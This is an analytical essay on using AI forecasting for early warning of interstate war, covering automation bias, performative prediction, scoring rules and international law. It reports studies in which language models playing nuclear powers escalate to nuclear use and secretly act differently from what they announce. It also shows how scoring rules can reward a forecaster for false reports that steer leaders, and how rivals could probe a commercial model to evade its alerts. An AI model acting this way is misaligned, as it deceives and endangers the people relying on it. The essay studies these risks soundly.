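If two rivals rely on similar models and public data, both may misread the same event in the same way. How dangerous this is depends on what it takes to start a war. Suppose each side's system raises a false alarm in 5 percent of crises.

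| What it takes to start a war | Chance of war if the errors are unrelated | Chance of war if the errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides alarmed | 0.25% | 5% |
| One side alarmed | 9.75% | 5% |

If a calm rival can stop a crisis, as the Americans may have done by not responding to the Soviet alert of November 1983, shared errors make war 20 times as likely, because the second government no longer acts as a check on the first. When striking first has a large advantage, one frightened state is enough to start a war, and shared errors roughly halve the risk because there are fewer crises in which either government panics.

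*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) gives some evidence of how alike the models are. Chupilkin asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rate their willingness to invade an invented country from 0 to 100. Almost all gave the most weight to public support at home and the probability of victory. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was oddly less willing to invade when victory was likely. Average willingness to invade also ranged from about 2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so governments using these two models would have received very different advice.

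Using the same model on both sides does not guarantee a particular outcome. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers, and sometimes one model played both. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signaling. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. The two pairs played different scenarios, so the models alone may not explain the contrast.

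Rival governments also have secret data, and outsiders do not know which models China's military uses for warning. Shared errors may be more common within one government than between rivals. If three agencies ask the same chatbot the same question, their agreement is little more evidence than one answer, much as a single NATO exercise could set off five of the KGB's indicators at once.

### An adversary who learns what sets off the alarm

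Egypt used military exercises to deceive Israel's analysts before the 1973 war, and software could make this kind of deception easier. If a government relies on a commercial model, a rival can buy access to the same model and test a thousand versions of a troop movement to see which ones it rates as harmless. The rival can also move a real unit and watch whether the government goes on alert. An automated procedure would probably respond more consistently than a group of officers, so the rival would learn faster what triggers an alert.

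The usual purpose of deceiving a warning system would be to keep it from raising the alarm before a surprise attack. But a state that wants its neighbor to strike first could try to trigger a false alarm, and so could a third country that would gain from a war between the other two. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or deceive algorithms that watch for missile launches. He adds that developers must train these algorithms mainly on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones, which makes mistakes more likely.

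Some inputs are much easier to fake than others. A government can plant news stories to influence software that codes the news, but it needs real divisions or very good decoys to produce misleading satellite images. No public source describes a state deliberately setting off another state's AI warning system. A peaceful rival could also use knowledge of which signals its neighbor's software monitors to avoid alarming that neighbor by accident.

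### The case for machine forecasts

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes letting AI decide on nuclear strikes but wants the Pentagon to use it to predict how an enemy would respond to them. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (August 2026), he imagines a model of Chinese decision-making that estimates the response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. His invented odds are:

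- 68 percent that China would attack American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons
- 20 percent that it would do nothing
- 10 percent that it would destroy the American base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2 percent that it would use a nuclear weapon on Hawaii

If AI models can predict such responses better than people can, Peters argues, it is irresponsible not to use them.

The argument has force because planners already have to make this guess, and a written figure of 12 percent for a nuclear response at least gives other officials something to dispute. But the example omits the odds of nuclear use if the United States left the base alone, which the president would also need. It would also be hard to tell whether the true figure was 12 percent or 3 percent, since there has never been a comparable strike on a nuclear power.

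*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining. Better forecasts could help prevent war.

Satellites corrected false fears of a missile gap within about a year. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in 2021 that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in militarized disputes with many deaths. This is among the best evidence that machines can prevent conflict by correcting false fears, although satellites show what a rival has rather than what it intends. A rival also has good reason to hide its intentions from any software it knows about.

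**Earlier warning.** A government that expects a crisis in three months can send envoys, shelter its aircraft and consult allies before it has to think about mobilizing. But an early forecast is usually less certain, sometimes because the rival has not yet decided what to do. The American warning about Ukraine left time for diplomacy, but Russia still invaded.

Using a model could reduce wishful thinking, because a model has no budget to defend, unlike the US Air Force in 1960, and no career at stake, unlike the officials who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. AI systems now answer general forecasting questions about as well as professional forecasters. But people still choose a model's data, write its instructions and decide which of its answers to pass on. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's forecasts were also wishful, tending to be milder than the moves its opponents then made.

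A rival may have forecasting software too. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, Patrick Cronin worries that Chinese or North Korean planners will ignore American warnings if they believe AI has correctly predicted what the United States will do. A forecast could encourage an invasion of Taiwan if it confidently and wrongly predicted that the United States would not defend the island, or prevent one if it accurately predicted that the United States would fight. Cronin does not claim to know which is more likely.

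### How people treat a machine's advice

All these arguments depend on how far people trust what the machine tells them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has contributed to deaths. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot air-defense system, which crews were in the habit of relying on, failed in two accidents that killed three people. Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can also kill. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

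*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a security setting. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

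People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed. The probability of changing an answer after the AI's advice was about 20 percent among those with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with some, and 16 percent among those with the most. People followed the human most often if the adviser had supposedly gone through extensive testing and training, but followed the AI more if the adviser was still in training.

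In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

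The cadets' greater skill is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did well in practice changed their answers less. The public also took the survey in 2022, and the cadets took it in 2025, when far more people had used chatbots.

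A minister who receives a forecast of war is closer to the public's position than to the cadets'. The cadets learned how far to trust their own eyes through practice rounds with immediate feedback, and nobody gets such practice for wars. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying quality, presumably because they stop checking it. If so, better forecasting software could leave leaders less prepared for its errors.

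### What a number does to a decision

Software usually gives a probability as a number, while intelligence analysts have tended to write "likely" or "very likely". A common worry is that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public. In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65 percent.

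People were more cautious when they saw numbers instead of words. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Perhaps those who read "65 percent" also thought about the remaining 35 percent. In a second group of 208 officials, who also judged a drone strike and aid to a foreign army, support for action fell by only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public who read the same scenarios were more cautious by 0.45 points.

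This is good evidence that a number by itself does not make officials reckless. It is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to warnings of attack, because the cautious choice in these scenarios was to wait. If a rival is forecast to strike within a week, waiting is also risky, and a cautious official might mobilize sooner. The probabilities in the scenarios also came from human analysts, so the experiment cannot show whether officials would treat a machine's number differently.

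The same researchers found that people were more overconfident when they estimated probabilities as percentages than when they chose from a list of phrases, especially if they were already poor at estimating. More recently, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found flaws in how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty, though two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Outperforming an unaided official is therefore a fairly weak test of a machine.

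### Language models that decide on war

Other researchers have let language models make the decisions themselves. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Payne also cites a study from the same year in which Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected them.

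Chupilkin tested which facts made a language model favor war. He wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as expected deaths and international condemnation, then gave each of the 640 resulting versions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 times. Its support for invading averaged 35 out of 100, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High public support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high probability of victory raised it by about 23. No single drawback lowered the score by more than about 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect.

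One of the five scenarios is called "preemptive war", but most historians would call it preventive. It resembles the Iraq war of 2003, in that intelligence services warn that a country may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, but nobody expects it to attack soon. The seven facts also did not include the probability of an enemy attack, so the experiment cannot show how a model would react to a more alarming forecast.

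Payne's games come closer to a real crisis because each side faces an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table counts both sides when a model played against itself, so each percentage is out of 14.

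| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures include nuclear use in response to the other side's nuclear use. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, which it did by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

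Deadlines had the clearest effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limits from that of other details in those scenarios. Still, the result supports the worry about speed and suggests that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another.

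The most damaging forecasts in these games were forecasts of calm. Shortly before one nuclear strike by GPT-5.2, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but then predicted another threat. An official who read only the prediction would have missed that warning. Fear played a part in other games. In one, Claude recognized that both sides might be mistaking defensive steps for preparations to attack, and it backed off. In another, it recognized a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway, reasoning that retreat would encourage every rival.

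We can't conclude from Payne's games that these models would start a nuclear war nine times in ten. The games had winners and losers, and some of the instructions encouraged risk, including one that told the rising power its opportunity might not come again. The models lost nothing by destroying an invented country, just as the people in the aircraft experiments lost nothing by shooting at a picture. Companies have since released much more capable models, which may behave quite differently.

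The experiments on people did not include a rival. Payne's games did, but the rival saw only the other side's announcements and actions, not its forecasts. Every player also made a forecast on every turn, so the games cannot show whether players would have escalated less without forecasting.

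## How can these systems be tested and used without setting off what they warn of?

A government that buys a warning system will want proof that it works, but the usual test cannot provide it. In that test, developers hold back a small part of the past data, such as the last year, and see how well the model predicts it (Mittermaier, 2026, *The role of theory in conflict prediction*).

Suppose that state B sometimes masses troops on A's border, that A always mobilizes in response, and that B then attacks one time in ten. Suppose also that B would attack half the time if A did not mobilize. A model trained on this record learns that massed troops mean a 10 percent chance of attack. It also passes a test on a held-back year, because A mobilized that year too, so neither the training data nor the test reveals the higher risk without mobilization.

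Simple models have this problem as much as complicated ones. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, argue that the most reliable forecasts of political violence often come from models that use only recent outcomes, and a government's responses change those outcomes.

Counting correct alarms doesn't show how many attacks a system would prevent. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) used simulated trials of models whose alerts trigger an intervention. The number of correct first alerts was an upper limit on the number of bad outcomes prevented. The number of correct alerts counted over the whole period was sometimes far above the number prevented and sometimes far below it. A system that catches 18 attacks out of 20 would therefore prevent at most 18, and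 none if the warnings come too late to use.

### Where there are many cases

Researchers who study civil war have far more data. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) used over four million newspaper articles and each country's history of violence to forecast, month by month, whether fighting would break out in about 190 countries. Almost 90 percent of the 2,112 outbreaks in its data came within two years of earlier fighting. The monthly risk of an outbreak is close to 40 percent just after a conflict ends, but about 0.2 percent in countries that have been at peace for more than ten years. Mueller and Rauh call predicting outbreaks in these peaceful countries the hard problem, and a war between two nuclear powers would be even harder to predict.

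They then asked when a forecast justifies intervening. If an outbreak costs $100 billion and a $1 billion intervention stops a coming outbreak one time in four, intervening before a real outbreak saves $25 billion on average, so it pays when the risk is above about 4 percent. The best threshold for their model, given its actual errors, was 4.7 percent. Only 16 percent of the alarms at that threshold would have been right, but acting on them would still have been worthwhile. If interventions work only one time in twenty, the best threshold rises to nearly 20 percent.

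This calculation assumes that the model will perform as well in use as in testing, which Mueller and Rauh say is realistic only if neither the forecast nor the policymaker changes the risk. They add that published forecasts might change what local and foreign leaders believe, making the forecasts self-fulfilling or wrong. It can also be hard to distinguish a false alarm from a prevented outbreak. In 2014 the model rated Lesotho as high-risk during a political crisis that included gunfire and a reported coup attempt. Mueller and Rauh's data record no outbreak, so the alarm counts as an error, but neighboring governments were mediating in Lesotho by September and may have prevented one.

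The effect of a response can sometimes be estimated separately. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) describe countries as moving between stages of risk, and treat a policy as changing the odds of each move. The International Monetary Fund tends to lend where the risk of conflict is already high, so a simple comparison would make its loans look like a cause of war. After correcting for this, Mueller and colleagues found that the loans reduced the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

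A warning agency would need to make the same correction for mobilization. To do so, it would need cases in which the danger was similar but the response differed, and a single pair of rivals rarely has enough crises to provide them.

### One forecast for each decision

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by giving a probability for each action the user might take instead of a single number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts of this kind. Climate scientists make them when they project temperatures for several levels of pollution. In the earlier deterrence case, "0.5 if we do not mobilize, 0.1 if we do" was correct although no single number was. This kind of forecast also still works after retraining, because A files each outcome under the action it took. A quiet month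 after a mobilization changes only the second number.

The alternative is to look for a single number that stays accurate after people react to it. For models with many parameters, this can be computationally infeasible. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove that once a model affects its data too strongly for simple retraining to converge, finding a stable version is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

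Conditional forecasts work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that when analysts know only what influences what, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the action cuts the link between forecast and outcome. They admit this may be hard to justify in practice.

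A leak breaks the condition. Suppose B's spies read A's report and see "0.5" next to "do not mobilize". B now knows that A expects an attack and may call off its surprise attack, although A has done nothing. The chance of attack falls to 0.2, say, and the forecast is wrong. If A's analysts write 0.2 instead, B concludes that A is not worried, and the chance goes back to 0.5. The forecast for not mobilizing now has the same defect as the single number.

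A's forecast can influence B even if B never steals it. After reading an alarming forecast, A's cabinet may mobilize faster, recall its ambassador and cancel all air force leave. The condition "A mobilizes" therefore covers several different actions, and the forecast affects which of them B sees. Analysts can try to account for each channel separately, but three channels, such as mobilization, a leak and the recall of an ambassador, would require eight forecasts, one for each combination. A's leaders also control only some of those events.

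Hidden causes are just as hard to deal with. If A's leaders mobilize because an agent in B's capital has warned them of an attack, attacks will often follow mobilization even if mobilization never provokes one. The IMF case has the same problem, and here the agent's report may be too secret to include in the data.

### When a good score rewards steering

Anyone who trains or pays forecasters needs a scoring rule, a formula that grades each forecast against what happened. A rule is "proper" if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper, but the proof assumes that forecasts don't change events.

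*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper's formula for the readers' reaction has three self-consistent forecasts, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Working through the formula shows that the AI gets the smallest average squared error by instead announcing that a run is certain, after which a run happens about 95 percent of the time. A forecast of 10 percent would have been accurate, and the bank would have survived nine times in ten, but the average squared error would have been 0.09 instead of 0.054.

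Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like the earlier coin example, where the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

Conditional forecasts do not solve this. Suppose the true chance of attack is 0.3 if A stays put and 0.9 if it mobilizes, and A's leaders choose whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster reports both chances accurately, A stays put, and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.21. A dishonest forecaster reports 0.95 for staying put and 0.9 for mobilizing, so A mobilizes. An attack is then three times as likely, but the forecaster's average squared error is only 0.09. Nobody checks the 0.95, because A did not stay put. Boeken and colleagues, who discuss a similar example, prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general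 avoid rewarding false reports when forecasts influence actions.

They and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest several repairs, and Alan Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests another.

| Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Grade forecasters by how well things turn out for the leaders, plus a small bonus for accuracy | Agreed values for war and peace, a known minimum gap between the options, and leaders who always follow the forecast |
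| Subtract the error that even a perfect forecaster would make | At least two outcomes for every action taken |
| Give more weight to results that follow rarely chosen actions | Leaders who sometimes choose at random, with known odds |
| Pay a fixed salary and penalize forecasters who fail an audit | Auditors who can tell a false forecast from a true one |
| Design a special rule for yes-or-no events | A limit on how far a forecast can move the event |

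The second repair removes the reward for making outcomes more predictable. Even a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25 on events with a chance of 0.5, and 0.09 on events with a chance of 0.9. If the scoring rule subtracts this unavoidable error, forecasters gain nothing by steering events toward the more predictable case. But estimating it requires keeping the army in its barracks in at least two crises and sending it to the border in at least two others, all with the same forecast. The last repair assumes that a forecast has limited influence, so it fails if crossing a threshold leads the cabinet to mobilize. It also can't handle more than two outcomes, such as attack, blockade and peace.

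Chan's salary-and-audit scheme resembles a civil servant's job and may be the most practical of the five for human analysts. But Chan does not know how to penalize an algorithm, and notes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one.

Repeatedly retraining the software on the latest results also means it is no longer rewarded for steering outcomes, but the forecast it settles on still depends on where it starts. In the bank example, software that starts above 60 percent settles on 90 percent.

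### Forecasts that nobody reads

Agencies can test a system by storing its forecasts in a dated file that leaders cannot open, which auditors later compare with events. Because nobody reads the forecasts beforehand, they cannot affect what happens. *CERES* (2026), a warning system for severe food shortages, does part of this. It grades its forecasts in a public ledger, and no aid or funding system acts on them automatically. But anyone can read its forecasts, so people may still respond to them.

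A silent log shows how well the software predicts B given A's usual behavior. It does not show what B would do if A did nothing, because A's leaders are still acting on their human analysts' advice. Cases also accumulate slowly. With a rival that attacks about once in 40 years, ten years of logging the earlier system, which gives false alarms in 5 percent of quiet months, would produce about six alarms, probably all false. Logging smaller events, such as missile tests and border clashes, gives more cases but may only show that the software predicts those smaller events well.

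The worst outcome of silent testing, in which a system logs forecasts that nobody reads, is that an unread forecast turns out to be right. No agency could defend having withheld a correct warning of invasion, so governments would probably let somebody read the log in an emergency. The test would then no longer be silent in the crises that matter most.

### Slowing the path to force

Agencies can require analysts to write next to each warning the most likely harmless explanation and what they would expect to see next if it were true. This would have helped the KGB, whose catalog treated exercises and museum repairs as pretexts. But in October 1973 Israel's analysts had a harmless explanation for nearly everything, and they were wrong. The prediction is therefore more useful than the explanation, because it can be checked. If troops are on an exercise, it should end and they should go home.

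Experimental support for such methods is weak. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a test, with 50 intelligence analysts, of a well-known technique for comparing rival explanations. They found mixed evidence that the technique reduced bias, and it may have made the analysts' judgments less consistent.

Checking a warning independently before using force worked in the case of the Chinese ship, when officials went back to the original intelligence. But such checks take time, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) counts a warning that arrives too late to use as a failure, just like one that never comes. On the morning of the 1973 attack, Israel had about ten hours between the decisive report and the first shots.

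Waiting for a check is still often better than striking at once. The state in the earlier example loses 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, and it puts the chance of attack at 45 percent. If a one-day check would reveal for certain whether B will attack, waiting is better unless the chance that B attacks during that day is above 37 percent. If the check would expose only a quarter of false alarms, the limit falls to about 9 percent. Waiting for even this weaker check therefore makes sense if leaders expect an attack sometime this month, but not if they expect one tonight.

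Governments can also take cheap, reversible steps while they wait. Applying Mueller and Rauh's rule to invented numbers gives each step its own threshold. In this example, an attack on an unprepared country causes a loss of 100.

| Step | Cost | Loss it saves if B attacks | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter the aircraft | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
| Call up some reserves | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Mobilize fully | 10 | 30 | 33% |

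If full mobilization also has a 5 percent chance of provoking an attack that B had not planned, its threshold rises to about 40 percent. Responding in steps can also restore a single correct forecast by making a state's reaction to the forecast more gradual. But even a first step can alarm a rival, as Russia's secret preparations alarmed Moltke in July 1914.

Diplomatic steps alarm people less. The European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2024) describes an EU warning system that reviews conflict risks every year and can lead to mediation or economic aid. Early action of this kind seems to be good value in civil conflicts. In simulations by Mueller and colleagues, each dollar spent returned $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and $27 in countries already suffering heavy fighting. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues write in *If You Only Have a Hammer* that how early to act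 depends on how good the forecasts are. No one has comparable figures for wars between states.

Separating forecasters from planners would remove one motive for slanted numbers, such as the US Air Force's interest in a large missile gap. But a conditional forecast needs a list of possible actions, which only the planners have. A reasonable compromise is for the planners to submit their options first, without saying which they prefer, and for the forecasters to give a numerical forecast for each. Separation does not guarantee a good result. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against the accepted view, and the unit did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023.

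### Talking to the rival

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963 and first used it in a serious crisis during the June 1967 war. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were taking off to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might reasonably have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

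A hotline lets a state explain an alarming action before the rival's analysts or software have to infer the reason. It works only if the rival answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. A call that reveals the caller's fear can also lead a rival that would gain by striking first to attack sooner.

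A state reveals less by asking about specific troops than by sharing a probability. In 1986 European states, the United States and Canada agreed in Stockholm to announce large exercises 42 days ahead and to invite observers to the biggest. The rules would have covered many of the movements the KGB's catalog treated as suspicious, though not a command-post exercise like Able Archer. A later version let states demand an explanation for unusual activity. Ukraine did so in February 2022, and its foreign minister said that Russia had not replied. The lack of a reply was informative, but the request did not prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later.

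A published warning reaches allies and the public as well as the rival, and the American warnings before that invasion had mixed results. A published forecast is also hard to withdraw, because leaders who have told the world that an attack is coming may find it embarrassing to stand down, even when new evidence gives them reason to.

### Can a forecast make a first strike lawful?

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally and reject any first strike. Others allow a strike against an imminent attack, and usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice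 of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Webster's test concerns time and alternatives more than probability. A forecast of a 60 percent chance of attack within three months leaves time for diplomacy, so the earlier a warning comes, the less it helps to justify a strike. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British foreign ministry, proposed a looser standard that also considers the attack's probability and likely scale, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. A machine's probability estimate is easier to use under this standard, but many preventive attacks would also be easier to justify. Israel argued that it had to destroy the Osirak reactor before the reactor began operating, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

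In 2019 the legal scholars Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray predicted that governments would inevitably use machine learning in deciding whether to use force. They thought it might make some uses of force more accurate and easier to defend, but that governments might also abuse it or rely on it in ways that led to worse decisions. Erskine and Miller, who draw on their work, distinguish software that advises leaders from automated self-defense, in which a machine itself starts the fighting, for example by responding to a cyberattack. The law is fairly simple if the machine detects an attack already under way. If it acts on a forecast, Webster's test is much harder to meet, because his "no moment for deliberation" described an emergency, and a government that left the decision to a machine would have chosen to give up the time to deliberate.

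Conditional forecasts would often weaken the legal case for a strike. If A's own analysts say that mobilizing would cut the chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.1, A has an alternative and does not need to strike. Rubio's forecast that Iran would retaliate for an Israeli attack has a similar weakness as a legal argument if Washington could have persuaded Israel to wait.

A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the Security Council, where other governments will ask for evidence. A system's forecast of a 95 percent chance of attack is poor evidence, because nobody has a long enough record of similar crises to show that such probabilities are accurate. Officials would do better to present the evidence behind the forecast, such as intercepted orders or missiles being fueled. If that evidence shows that an attack is imminent, the state can make its case without mentioning the forecast.
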